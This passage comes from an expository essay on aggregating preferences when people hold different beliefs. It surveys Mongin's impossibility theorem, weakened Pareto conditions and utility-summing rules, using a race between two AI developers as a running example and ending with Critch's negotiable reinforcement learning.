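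Mongin admits that facts and values are hard to separate even in judgements about consequences. People think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they have learned from scientists about its effects. A large fortune is worth much less to someone who knows they will die tomorrow. An observer who defers to the parties only about consequences therefore still defers to some of their factual beliefs.

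### Trade between people who disagree

Disregarding every agreement between people with different beliefs would rule out much ordinary commerce. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance that fire will destroy a house worth $300,000, and an insurance company thinks the chance is 0.5%. If the premium is $2,000, the owner expects to be $1,000 better off on average, and the company expects to make $500. Each thinks the other has misjudged the odds, but hardly anyone would want the government to disregard their agreement.

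In this case the agreement doesn't depend on the two sides having different beliefs. If the owner accepted the company's figure, the premium would be $500 more than the expected loss, and an owner whom a fire would ruin might still gladly pay it. The two developers agree to race only because their beliefs differ. If they shared the same beliefs, at least one of them would want the pause. The same is true of a pure bet between two people who care only about their average winnings, since neither would have any reason to bet if they agreed on the odds.

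Most governments nevertheless allow some betting, and respect for people's choices is a good reason to do so. But allowing a bet is different from judging that it makes the world better. Mongin distinguishes deciding from preferring. Two adults may have a right to decide what to do with their own money, and an observer can respect that right without sharing their preference. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, point out that the bridge and the duel raise different questions, because the bridge is a public good that a government would provide, while the duel is a private transaction that the law might endorse. The argument from respect is better suited to private transactions, especially those that affect only the people who agreed to them. It would do little to justify a race between AI developers that put everyone else at risk.

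### Before the fact and after the fact

Welfare economists disagreed over these questions well before Mongin's theorem. The *ex ante* (before the fact) criterion assumes that each party ranks acts by its own expected utility, and applies the Pareto principle to those rankings. The *ex post* (after the fact) criterion applies the Pareto principle only to consequences, state by state, and requires the observer to rank acts by the observer's own expected utility. Mongin and Pivato explain that the impossibility theorem can be restated as a conflict between these two criteria.

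The names are slightly misleading, because observers use both criteria before they know the outcome. Mongin suggests that the schools really disagree about whether unanimity should count when the parties hold different probabilities. Writers in the ex post school, of whom the economist Peter Hammond is the best known, accept unanimity about a lottery when everyone agrees on its odds.

In the race, the ex post version of the principle requires nothing, because the developers disagree whoever would win. If A would win, A prefers racing and B prefers the pause, and if B would win, their preferences are reversed. The observer has to use its own probabilities and decide how to weight the developers' interests. The ex post school has a strong argument if the observer weights them equally. The average utility of the race is then −2 whoever wins, against 0 for the pause. An observer that endorses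 the race because both developers want it already knows that it will consider the result worse than the pause, and it is hard to see why it should approve something it is certain to regret.

The ex post approach also has drawbacks. It doesn't specify where the observer's probabilities should come from, beyond the vague advice to take all relevant information into account. And the observer must find out the parties' probabilities and utilities separately, whereas an ex ante observer needs only their rankings.

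A deeper objection is that what we call a consequence can really be another act with uncertain results. Mongin finds this objection powerful and credits it to the philosopher John Broome and to Hild, Jeffrey and Risse. We treated "A leads" as a consequence when describing the race, but what it would be like for A to lead depends on many further uncertainties. If disagreement about probabilities makes unanimity about acts suspect, it should also make unanimity about such consequences suspect. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, add that an ex post observer's preference can keep reversing as the observer analyses the same choice in more detail.

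Their chapter in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrates this with a dinner. Alice and Bob must either both have dessert or both go without. Going without is worth 0 to each of them, while dessert is worth 8 to Alice and 4 to Bob. The observer adds their utilities and averages their probabilities.

| Possible dessert | Alice's probability | Alice's utility | Bob's probability | Bob's utility | Average probability | Summed utility |
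|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 1/4 | −16 | 3/4 | 16 | 1/2 | 0 |
| – chocolate | 1/8 | 68 | 1/2 | −136 | 5/16 | −68 |
| – vanilla | 1/8 | −100 | 1/4 | 320 | 3/16 | 220 |
| Pie | 3/4 | 16 | 1/4 | −32 | 1/2 | −16 |

If the observer treats "dessert" as a single consequence, dessert is worth 8 + 4 = 12, so the observer favours it. If the observer distinguishes ice cream from pie, dessert is worth 0 − 8 = −8, so the observer opposes it. If the observer also distinguishes chocolate from vanilla, dessert is worth −21.25 + 41.25 − 8 = 12, and the observer favours it again. Dessert is worth 8 to Alice and 4 to Bob at every stage, so an ex ante observer would always order it. Hild and his co-authors show that the ex post observer's reversals can continue without end, and they report that the problem can arise for any ex post rule that respects unanimity about consequences.

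Broome's own chapter in the same book contains the best reply for the ex post side. He defines an outcome as a complete history of the world that leaves nothing uncertain. He gives up the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects but thinks disagreement over probabilities doesn't undermine the version for complete histories. Hild and his co-authors accept that the reversals would disappear if the observer could work with fully specified states, but they think this is beyond human powers. Broome concedes that nobody knows the outcome of an act until history has ended. His version of the principle is therefore safe from the objection, but an observer who has to decide before then can't apply it directly.

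Mongin thinks the ex post school would face a problem even without uncertainty. In a variant of the bridge example, everyone knows the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and dislike the second, and the "sentimentalists" do the opposite. Suppose each group assigns a utility of 3 to the effect it likes and −1 to the other. Both groups then want the bridge, for opposed reasons, and Mongin again denies that the observer must agree. This variant is less convincing than the original. The bridge is worth +2 to each group, so any observer who gives positive weight to both groups' utilities will favour it. In the race, by contrast, most weights lead the observer to reject what both developers want.

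Hild and his co-authors aren't comfortable with the ex ante criterion either. They conclude that a liberalism which respects unanimity and tolerates diversity needs "irrational people or an irrational society". A defender of the ex ante criterion could answer that societies don't have beliefs and so don't need a single coherent probability distribution. This is more plausible for a nation than for a regulator who has to decide whether a particular risk is acceptable. Mongin and Pivato think the problem of uncertain consequences favours the ex ante criterion only if the two criteria are the only options. If there are workable compromises between them, they argue, the same problem may be a reason to adopt one instead.

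## Weaker unanimity conditions that survive disagreement

Most of the proposed compromises keep the Pareto principle for only some agreements, and they differ over which ones. Some also determine how the observer must combine the parties' probabilities and utilities, even though they apply directly to only a few of the choices the observer might face.

### Agreement about both rankings

In the same paper as the bridge example, Mongin tried out a narrower principle, under which a shared preference binds the observer if and only if the parties also agree on the probability ranking and the utility ranking behind it. The two developers disagree about who is more likely to win the race and about whose lead would be better, so their shared preference doesn't bind the observer, who may prefer the pause.

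This restriction also blocks the impossibility proof, because the proof depends on a spurious agreement. Mongin reports that an observer can satisfy the restricted principle without copying any of the parties.

The principle is clearest when there are only two possible consequences, because the parties' rankings then settle their choice. With three, the exact figures also matter. Suppose that two auditors assign a full release a utility of 1 if the safeguards hold and 0 if they fail, and place a limited release in between. The first gives the safeguards a 55% chance of holding and values the limited release at 0.6. The second gives them a 90% chance and values the limited release at 0.95. Both auditors prefer the limited release, and they agree on every ranking. But an observer that combined the second auditor's probability with the first auditor's utilities would prefer the full release,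 valuing it at 0.9 and the limited one at 0.6. Agreement on rankings can still hide differences in probability and utility that cancel out.

Mongin gave up the principle for another reason. Suppose everybody prefers consequence c to consequence d, with everyone's utility scaled to 1 for c and 0 for d. A bet that leads to c if event E happens and to d otherwise then has an expected utility equal to the probability of E. If all the parties think E more likely than not, they all prefer betting on E to betting against it, and they agree on both rankings. The observer must share this preference, so it must also think E more likely than not. The principle therefore leads to event unanimity, the rule that the observer must accept any judgement of relative likelihood that all the parties share. Mongin thinks this rule is wrong, because the parties may agree only through complementary ignorance, with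 each lacking evidence that another has.

### Agreement about the odds

In their paper on the duel, Gilboa and colleagues replaced agreement on rankings with agreement on exact probabilities. They call an act a lottery if all the parties assign the same probability to each of its possible outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition requires the observer to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the parties are. The condition doesn't apply to the race, because A thinks the probability that A leads is 85% and B thinks it is 15%.

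If states can be divided as finely as one likes, the condition holds exactly when the observer's probabilities are a linear combination of the parties' probabilities and its utilities are a linear combination of their utilities. The proof starts from events whose probability everyone agrees on.

Suppose every party gives event E a probability of one half, and the observer values two consequences, x and y, differently. One act leads to x if E happens and to y otherwise, and another does the reverse. Both acts are lotteries and every party is indifferent between them, so the observer must be too. This is possible only if the observer also gives E a probability of one half.

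Now suppose each party considers two events, F and G, equally likely. For example, A gives both 30%, and B gives both 60%. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that there is a third event, H, to which every person, including the observer, assigns half their probability for F plus half their probability that G doesn't happen. A's probability for H is 0.15 + 0.35, and B's is 0.30 + 0.20. Since both equal one half, the observer's must as well, so the observer also considers F and G equally likely.

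The observer's probability for an event therefore depends only on the parties' probabilities for it. Lyapunov's theorem also shows that the observer's probability for an event midway between two others must be midway between its probabilities for those two. Only a weighted sum behaves like this:

p₀(E) = v₁p₁(E) + v₂p₂(E) + … + vₙpₙ(E).

The weights add up to one because everyone is certain that some state is true. For the utilities, Lyapunov's theorem lets us divide the states into events with any probabilities we choose, such as one-sixth and five-sixths, so that all the parties and the observer agree on those probabilities. Acts that depend only on these events work like Harsanyi's lotteries, so his theorem gives the weighted sum of utilities.

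Under Mongin's impossibility theorem, the same weights had to apply to both probabilities and utilities, but here they can differ. An observer might trust A's forecasts twice as much as B's while giving their interests equal weight. The observer would then put A's chance of winning at about 62% and still value the race at −2.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Some may be negative, and the observer may even copy one party entirely, unless further conditions make every weight positive. Gilboa and colleagues still find the result encouraging for a political reason. If nobody could combine the views of a whole society, a ruling party with a narrow majority might feel excused from trying to represent everyone else. They argue that the impossibility theorem does not justify this, because it relies on an unconvincing version of the Pareto principle.

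### A belief that everyone could share

The restricted condition does not apply to some agreements that seem sound. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe a computer scientist, Agnes, who wants to start a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. Agnes thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. His expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Agnes and Barry disagree about the odds, so the deal is not a lottery in the 2004 sense, but their disagreement has little to do with why they agree to it. Both would still want the deal if they shared Barry's estimate of 30%, or any other estimate above one in six.

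The No-Betting Pareto condition captures this difference. A party is affected by a choice between two acts if they prefer one act's outcome to the other's in at least one state. The first act dominates the second if every affected party prefers it given their own beliefs, and if some single belief would lead them all to prefer it. Each developer needs more than a five-in-six chance of winning to prefer the race, and no single belief can give both that chance, so the condition gives the observer no reason to endorse the race.

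Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that one can check for a shared belief without searching all possible beliefs. A suitable belief exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the parties, there is at least one state in which the first act has a higher weighted utility than the second. Equal weights are enough to rule out the race, because its average utility is −2 whoever wins.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks a party, and the first player receives what that party gains from the first act in that state. A shared belief under which every party expects to gain is a way of picking states at random that gives the first player a positive expected payoff whichever party the opponent picks. By the minimax theorem, the first player has such a strategy unless the opponent can weight the parties so that their weighted average gain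 is not positive in any state.

The observer can apply this condition without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler imagine a regulator reviewing a trade between a pension fund and an investment bank. The regulator prescribes suitable utility functions, and the two institutions must produce a single belief under which both would gain, which is impossible if the trade is a pure bet.

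Because the shared belief can be anything, though, the condition sometimes accepts a belief that all the parties reject. Suppose that the race has a third possible result, a technology so beneficial that each developer gives it a utility of 10. Neither thinks this can happen, and they still want to race for the same reasons as before. But a shared belief that gave this result a 20% chance and each developer a 40% chance of leading would make the race worth

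0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = +0.4

to both of them. The race would now pass the test because of a possibility that played no part in either developer's decision. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler raise this problem themselves, and conclude that one must choose the set of states carefully. They still prefer not to limit the shared belief to the range of the parties' own beliefs. Once the parties disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they may all be.

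*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) also requires the shared belief to match every probability on which the parties agree. Both developers give the third result a probability of zero, so the shared belief must too, and the race fails again. But a small disagreement would undo this repair. If A gave the result a 0.1% chance and B gave it 0.2%, the 20% belief would be admissible again. To apply Qu's condition, the observer must also find out what the parties believe.

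An observer can use the No-Betting condition only to decide whether to accept a particular agreement, not to rank all the options or produce combined probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think this suits trades that people arrange for themselves, but that a country deciding whether to use nuclear power needs a complete ranking, such as the one the restricted condition provides. A regulator's decision about whether to permit a release is more like the nuclear power decision.

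### Agreement under every reasonable belief

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe was 90% sure that it did, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each man expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever won.

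An observer can reach this conclusion without knowing anything about the pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues treat every party's belief, and every weighted average of those beliefs, as reasonable. In one version of their belief-neutral criterion, the observer assigns a weight to each party's utility, then prefers one option to another if the weighted total of expected utilities is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one.

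With equal weights, the pause is better than the race under every reasonable belief, so the criterion requires the observer to prefer the pause. The same is true whenever A's weight is between 1/42 and 41/42. Outside that range, the race is better under some reasonable beliefs and the pause is better under others, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

A second version, without fixed weights, classes an option as inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may be different for each belief. For most beliefs in the developers' range, the pause is such an alternative. But if A's chance of winning is 85%, A would rather race than pause, because the race is worth 0.10 to A and −4.10 to B. Suppose the developers could instead hold a draw that gives A an 11% chance of being allowed to lead, with both pausing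 otherwise. This is worth 0.11 to A and −0.55 to B, so both do better than in the race. If such draws are possible, the race is inefficient under every reasonable belief.

The belief-neutral criterion is therefore more than a weaker Pareto principle, since it can require the observer to reject what all the parties want. Brunnermeier and colleagues justify this with the strong assumption that the observer knows some parties' beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, but not whose. They acknowledge that people may also disagree because they start from different assumptions, and it isn't obvious that an observer should overrule them in that case.

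In other cases the criterion gives no answer. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100. The bet then produces a net gain under Bob's belief and a net loss under Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in a market when the criterion can't classify any of the options. The truth can also lie outside the range of beliefs that the criterion considers. If all the forecasters put a risk between 1% and 2% when it is really 20%, an option can look safe under every reasonable belief and still be dangerous.

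Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, restrict the Pareto principle with a belief-proof condition, which makes unanimity binding only in relation to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that this condition is equivalent to averaging the parties' probabilities and utilities separately, with no negative weights. The developers' unanimous preference for the race isn't binding under this condition, because under any single belief at least one of them would prefer the pause.

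A later paper by the same pair, *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (Billot and Qu, 2022), instead has the parties repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others, weighted by how much confidence they have in each other. In one of its illustrations, the first person gives both people's views equal weight, while the second gives the first person's view a weight of one quarter. If the two developers used these weights, they would eventually agree that A had about a 38% chance of winning. The race would then be worth −2.7 to A and −1.3 to B, and neither would want it. This solution depends on the developers trusting each other's forecasts, which rivals in a race have little reason to do.

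### Separating the weights from the beliefs

The restricted and belief-proof conditions each determine the form of both the observer's values and its probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that one condition should not determine both, because how much each party's interests should count is an ethical question, while how likely an event is depends on evidence. The best way to combine beliefs may also vary with the situation, and it is not always an average.

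Studying the ethical question separately requires acts whose evaluation depends very little on people's beliefs. Suppose two forecasters disagree about the share of a country's electricity that data centres will use in ten years, a number between 0 and 1. The first thinks higher values are more likely, with a probability density that rises in a straight line from zero. The second has the mirror-image belief. They strongly disagree about whether the number will exceed one half, but they agree more closely about each successive decimal digit.

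| Event | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The number exceeds one half | 75% | 25% |
| Its first decimal digit is even | 45% | 55% |
| Its second decimal digit is even | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Its third decimal digit is even | 49.95% | 50.05% |

The same thing happens with any two smooth densities. Henri Poincaré used this effect in 1912 to explain why we can assign odds to a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it produces its results. Pivato and Tchouante extend it to much more general sets of states.

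Their Almost-Objective Pareto condition compares two sequences of acts. In each sequence, the possible consequences stay the same but depend on later and later digits, or on similar events. If every party clearly prefers the first sequence once the digits are late enough, the observer must not end up clearly preferring the second. As the parties' probabilities converge, the acts become almost the same as Harsanyi's lotteries. If all the parties rank at least one pair of lotteries the same way, the condition holds exactly when the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights. The condition does not restrict the observer's beliefs.

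Pivato and Tchouante handle beliefs with a second condition, Dichotomous Pareto. It applies to acts that share the same two possible consequences, when everyone, including the observer, prefers the same one. If all the parties consider one such act at least as good as another, the observer must agree. When everyone ranks acts by expected utility, the condition holds exactly when the observer's probabilities are a weighted average of the parties' probabilities. It does not constrain the weights for their utilities. The condition has counterparts for belief sets, such as the one in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025).

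Preferring one of these two-consequence acts to another means thinking it more likely to produce the better consequence. Dichotomous Pareto is therefore event unanimity stated in terms of acts, and Mongin's objection applies to it. The objection applies much less to the Almost-Objective condition, because new evidence about the number hardly changes anyone's odds for its distant digits. An observer can accept the Almost-Objective condition, reject the Dichotomous one and form its beliefs in some other way.

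Neither condition applies directly to the race. An observer that accepts the first condition must still value the race at a weighted sum of the developers' utilities. Most weights make this sum negative whoever wins, so the observer can usually reject the race without deciding whose forecast is better. But most decisions also require probabilities. The observer needs them if a release would be good in some states and bad in others, and the Almost-Objective condition does not help to find them.

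### What each condition needs to work

An observer can apply most of these conditions only if it knows the parties' probabilities, and a developer that wants a particular decision has a reason to misreport them. The No-Betting condition avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the parties actually believe, but for the same reason a belief that none of them would defend can satisfy it.

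All the conditions also take the parties' utilities for consequences as given, so they are still subject to the problem of uncertain consequences, which Hild and his co-authors illustrate with their dinner example.

| Condition | What the observer must know | Bad agreement it may endorse | Good agreement it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongin's tentative principle | How the parties rank events and consequences | One based on a shared judgement of likelihood that the parties' combined evidence refutes | Agnes and Barry's deal, since only Agnes thinks success likelier than failure |
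| Restricted Pareto | Which events have exactly the same probability for everyone | One based on odds that match only because each party lacks the others' evidence | Agnes and Barry's deal, since they disagree about the odds |
| No-Betting Pareto | The parties' utilities, and which act each prefers | The race, if it has a wonderful possible result that both developers rule out | A harmless bet between adults who can afford to lose |
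| Belief-neutral criterion | The parties' probabilities and utilities, and that some beliefs are distorted | One that looks good across the parties' range of beliefs when the truth lies outside it | The pillow bet, if Bob is right about the poison |
| Belief-proof Pareto | The parties' probabilities and utilities, and which beliefs are reasonable | One that looks good only because society considers the wrong beliefs reasonable | An investment that makes sense only under the belief of one well-informed party |
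| Almost-Objective Pareto | The parties' utilities, and a broad family of beliefs that includes theirs | None about ordinary events, though the observer's own beliefs may still lead it astray | Agnes and Barry's deal, and any other agreement about ordinary events |
| Dichotomous Pareto | How the parties compare the likelihood of events, and two consequences that everyone ranks alike | One based on a shared judgement of likelihood that the parties' combined evidence refutes | Any agreement that involves more than two consequences |

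## Keeping full unanimity by adding up each party's expected utility

Under all the conditions in the previous section, the observer need not follow some of the preferences that the parties share. One can instead keep the full Pareto principle and accept an observer whose preferences are less coherent. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, calls the first strategy the "Savage approach" and the second the "Pareto approach".

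The simplest rule of the second kind multiplies each party's expected utility for an act by that party's weight and adds up the results. If every party prefers one act to another, every term in the sum is higher for the first act, so the observer prefers it too. With positive weights, the rule also satisfies strong Pareto.

If the observer weights the two developers equally, racing has a value of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and pausing has a value of 0, so the observer endorses the race. But whichever developer wins, the two developers' utilities will add up to −4.

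### An observer without a probability

The sum can be positive because the observer multiplies A's utilities by A's probabilities and B's utilities by B's, rather than using a single probability that A would win. The table shows what each consequence contributes to the sum in each state.

| Consequence | If A would win | If B would win | In both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads | 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = +0.10 | 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × (−5) = −4.10 | −4 |
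| B leads | 0.85 × (−5) + 0.15 × 1 = −4.10 | 0.15 × (−5) + 0.85 × 1 = +0.10 | −4 |
| Joint pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Racing yields the +0.10 in both states. The observer values A's lead at +0.10 if A would win and −4.10 if B would, so its utilities are *state-dependent*, meaning that the value of a consequence depends on the state in which it occurs.

People's utilities often vary in this way. Sprumont recalls an example that Savage discussed with Aumann, about a man whose wife is gravely ill. He may think she will very likely die, but he cares little about what he would receive if she did, because he would not enjoy life without her. But in the developers' case, A's lead is worth 1 to A and −5 to B whichever state is true, and the observer's valuation changes only because the developers made different forecasts.

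In his paper on the insurer and its experts, Mongin considered dropping the axiom that rules out state-dependent utilities. The impossibility then disappears, whatever the parties' preferences, because the observer can add up their expected utilities. As in his impossibility proof, an observer who obeys the Pareto principle must use a weighted sum of these utilities.

Mongin found this solution unimpressive because state-dependent utilities leave the observer's probabilities undetermined. The contribution of +0.10 from A's lead could be a probability of one half times a utility of 0.20, or a probability of one tenth times a utility of 1. With matching changes elsewhere in the table, both descriptions produce the same ranking of acts. He wrote that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". An insurer using this rule could rank its policies but could not say how likely a claim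 was.

Mongin then tried to restore the probabilities with a method from the economists Karni, Schmeidler and Vind. People state which acts they prefer, and also which they would prefer if the states had given probabilities. The second set of answers shows how much each person values the consequences in each state, and from this one can infer the probabilities that person actually holds. Mongin required the observer to respect unanimity in both sets of answers.

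There are then dictators again, but only over parts of the problem. If the parties' utilities are affinely independent in every state of a group, the observer must copy one party's relative probabilities within that group. A similar result for utilities applies to a group of states where each party's tastes stay constant and the parties' probabilities are independent.

Mongin illustrates the limits of these results with two holidaymakers. In good weather, one cares only about whether they go climbing or canoeing, and the other only about whether they have a picnic or a swim. In bad weather, neither has any preference among the four. The first result applies to good weather and does not constrain the observer for bad weather. But the developers' tastes are the same in both states of the race, so the original impossibility still applies to them in full. Mongin also doubts whether the extra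 questions always make sense, since people may not know what they would prefer if they held different beliefs.

### A worse result in every state

An observer that prefers the race violates statewise dominance, because it ranks the pause's consequence higher in every state. The violation follows from the Pareto principle itself and does not depend on how the rule adds up expected utilities. Sprumont reports that Chambers and Hayashi showed in 2006 that, for some combinations of preferences, an observer who obeys the principle can't satisfy either of two further axioms of Savage's.

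Under one of these axioms, if one consequence is better than another, it must also be better when it occurs only in some event. The summing observer violates this axiom. It prefers a guaranteed pause, with a total of 0, to a guaranteed lead for A, with a total of −4. But if it starts with the pause in both states, it gains 0.10 by replacing the pause with A's lead in the state where A would win.

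The other axiom requires that someone's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prizes. Suppose the observer can have the pause in only one of the two states, and A will lead in the other. It prefers to have the pause if B would win, which is worth +0.10, than if A would win, which is worth −4.10, so it seems to think B is more likely to win. Now suppose B will lead if there is no pause. By the same arithmetic, the observer prefers to have the pause if A would win, as though A were more likely to win, so nobody could work out from these choices what it expects to happen.

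Sprumont offers two defences of the Pareto approach. The first is that probabilities in Savage's theory are only weights inferred from a person's choices, and they may reflect things other than the person's view of what is likely, as with the man whose wife is ill. If so, differences in probability do not show that anyone is mistaken, and it would be dangerous to override what everybody wants. However, Sprumont agrees that the principle is problematic when people disagree about what is likely. The developers disagree in this way, and so do auditors who give different estimates of the same risk, so the defence is weakest in the cases that a regulator is most likely to face.

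His second defence is that axioms designed for one person may not suit a ranking that summarises several people's preferences. If x is one person's favourite and the other's worst outcome, and y is the reverse, a coin toss between them seems fairer than either, because it gives both people a chance. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, an observer who is indifferent between x and y cannot prefer the toss. This is a good reason to relax the principle in general, but it gives little reason to relax it in the race example, where the pause already treats the two developers equally.

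Perhaps the observer could obey both unanimity and dominance if it could leave some pairs of acts unranked. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies parties and observers who may do this. Each attaches a penalty to every probability distribution, zero for the most plausible and higher for the less plausible. A party considers act f at least as good as act g if, under every distribution, f's expected utility plus the penalty is at least g's expected utility. So f can still count as at least as good as g when its expected utility is somewhat lower under an implausible distribution. Preferences of this form can be incomplete and even intransitive, but they always respect statewise dominance.

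The impossibility still holds. Nakamura assumes, as Mongin did, that the parties' utilities are independent, and proves that the Pareto principle then forces the observer to ignore at least one party unless all the parties share a most plausible distribution. Suppose one auditor's best estimate of a risk is 2% and another's is 3%, and each considers the other's figure almost as plausible as its own. The observer still cannot give weight to both, because as the difference between two acts shrinks, the penalties on other distributions outweigh it. Each auditor then ranks the acts by its best estimate alone, and the two disagree just as Mongin's parties do.

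### Putting the parties on one scale

To add up expected utilities, the observer also needs a common scale, and Sprumont objects that the theorems behind the sum provide no method for choosing one. If the choice may vary with everybody's preferences in any way, the formula hardly restricts the observer. Sprumont and several others therefore study *social welfare functions*, rules fixed in advance that assign the observer a ranking for every combination of preferences the parties might have.

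*Relative utilitarianism*, the best-known way of fixing the scale, assigns 0 to each party's worst consequence and 1 to its best, then adds up the parties' expected utilities. In the race, each developer assigns 0 to its rival's lead, 1 to its own lead, and five-sixths to the pause. Each developer gives itself an 85% chance of leading, so its expected utility from racing is 0.85. Adding the two developers together, racing beats the pause by 1.70 to 1.67.

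The scale now depends on which consequences count as possible. Sprumont gives an example with two patients who have different diseases. For each disease there may be no treatment, a good one or an excellent one, and the patient values these at 0, ½ and 1. If society can develop a good treatment for only one disease, relative utilitarianism ranks the two choices equally. Now suppose an excellent treatment for the second disease turns out to be impossible. The good treatment becomes the second patient's best possible outcome, its value rises to 1, and society should develop that one. The choice between the two good treatments therefore depends on whether an excellent treatment is possible, even though society isn't considering developing it.

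Sprumont's own rule avoids this by multiplying expected utilities. It sets the utility of each party's worst consequence to 0. The top of the scale doesn't have to be fixed, because changing a party's units multiplies every act's product by the same number and so doesn't change the ranking. He proves that weighted products are the only rules that satisfy weak Pareto, Pareto indifference, a continuity condition, and the requirement that the ranking must not change when a new consequence becomes possible, provided no party considers it worse than its old worst. The weights are exponents and may depend on the parties' beliefs. Using the rule still requires knowing each party's worst consequence, and discovering a worse one can reverse its rankings.

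Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, keep the scale from 0 to 1 and add a concern for equality. Their observer has a set of weightings and values each act by the lowest weighted sum it receives under any weighting in the set. If the set contains one weighting, the result is relative utilitarianism. If it contains every possible weighting, the observer considers only the party with the lowest expected utility.

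Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, uses the same scale but gives up full unanimity. His main axiom concerns a party that was indifferent between all acts and then acquires preferences. If the observer was indifferent between two acts, it should now adopt this party's preference between them, but only if the party's new beliefs and the observer's old ones agree on the outcome probabilities of each act. Brandl points out that without this restriction, the axiom would lead back to the full Pareto principle and to Mongin's impossibility. The restricted axiom and five further conditions require the observer to average the parties' beliefs and add up their rescaled utilities. The theorem needs at least three parties, but its formula is easy to apply to the race.

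| Rule, with equal treatment of both developers | Racing | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| Sprumont's product | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Kurata and Nakamura's rule, with all weightings allowed | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Brandl's rule | 1.00 | 1.67 |

The first three rules had to favour the race because both developers do. The rules differ in how they settle conflicts, and here the developers agree on what to do.

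### Whether beliefs may change the weights

A rule that covers all possible preferences must also specify whether a party's weight may depend on its beliefs. Using Sprumont's framework, Kurata and Nakamura state an axiom called *Belief Irrelevance*. It requires the observer to rank consequences that are certain to occur in the same way in any two situations that have the same possible consequences and the same rescaled utilities for everybody, and differ only in people's beliefs.

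Beliefs have no obvious bearing on consequences that are certain, but combined with the Pareto principle, this requirement also constrains the ranking of uncertain acts. Suppose an act has a rescaled expected utility of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and a new consequence is worth exactly 0.6 to A and 0.7 to B for certain. Kurata and Nakamura assume that adding a consequence between every party's best and worst does not change the ranking of the existing acts. Both developers are indifferent between the act and the new consequence, so the observer must be too. Every uncertain act has a certain counterpart of this kind, and the observer must rank the acts as it ranks their counterparts. If beliefs can't affect the ranking of the counterparts, they can affect the ranking of the acts only through each party's own expected utility.

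An observer that uses a weighted sum must therefore use fixed weights. If the rule also treats the parties symmetrically, the weights must be equal.

Without the axiom, some odd rules are possible. Sprumont describes one, which he does not recommend, that weights people in proportion to how many of them share their beliefs. If two of three auditors agree, each of those two gets two-fifths of the weight and the third gets one-fifth. The rule satisfies Sprumont's weaker State Neutrality condition, which requires only that renaming the states not affect the result, but it fails Belief Irrelevance. If the third auditor adopted the majority's forecast, all three weights would become equal, and the observer might reverse its ranking of two certain consequences although nobody's values had changed.

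Belief Irrelevance is attractive because how much a party's interests count should not depend on its forecasts, which is the reason Pivato and Tchouante gave for separating the two questions. But an observer that keeps full unanimity can satisfy the axiom only by ignoring how well each party forecasts. Suppose that A has an excellent forecasting record and B has a poor one. Under the restricted Pareto condition, an observer can trust A's probabilities more and still give both parties' interests equal weight. An observer that adds up expected utilities has only one weight for each party. If it raises A's weight because of A's record, A's interests will also count for more in choices where nothing is uncertain.

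### Weights that follow the evidence

So far, the observer has made a single choice. If it instead makes a plan that depends on what it will observe, the Pareto principle alone makes the weights shift. The AI researcher Andrew Critch derived this result in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) for a machine that acts on behalf of people with different beliefs and utilities. Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell developed it further in 2018. They call these people the system's principals.

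Suppose an AI system will make an observation o and then act, and its principals agree in advance on a policy that specifies what it will do after each possible observation. Principal i assigns o a probability Pᵢ(o) and expects utility Eᵢ(o) if the system observes o and follows the policy. Before the observation, principal i's expected utility from the policy is the sum of Pᵢ(o)Eᵢ(o) over all possible observations.

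A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal and at least as good for the rest. When the system can also randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. For two principals with weights w₁ and w₂, each observation adds

w₁P₁(o)E₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(o)

to this sum. The system's action after o affects only the terms for o, so it should choose the action that makes this expression as large as possible. In doing so, it treats the principals as if their weights were w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). Each principal's original weight has been multiplied by the probability that the principal gave to what the system observed.

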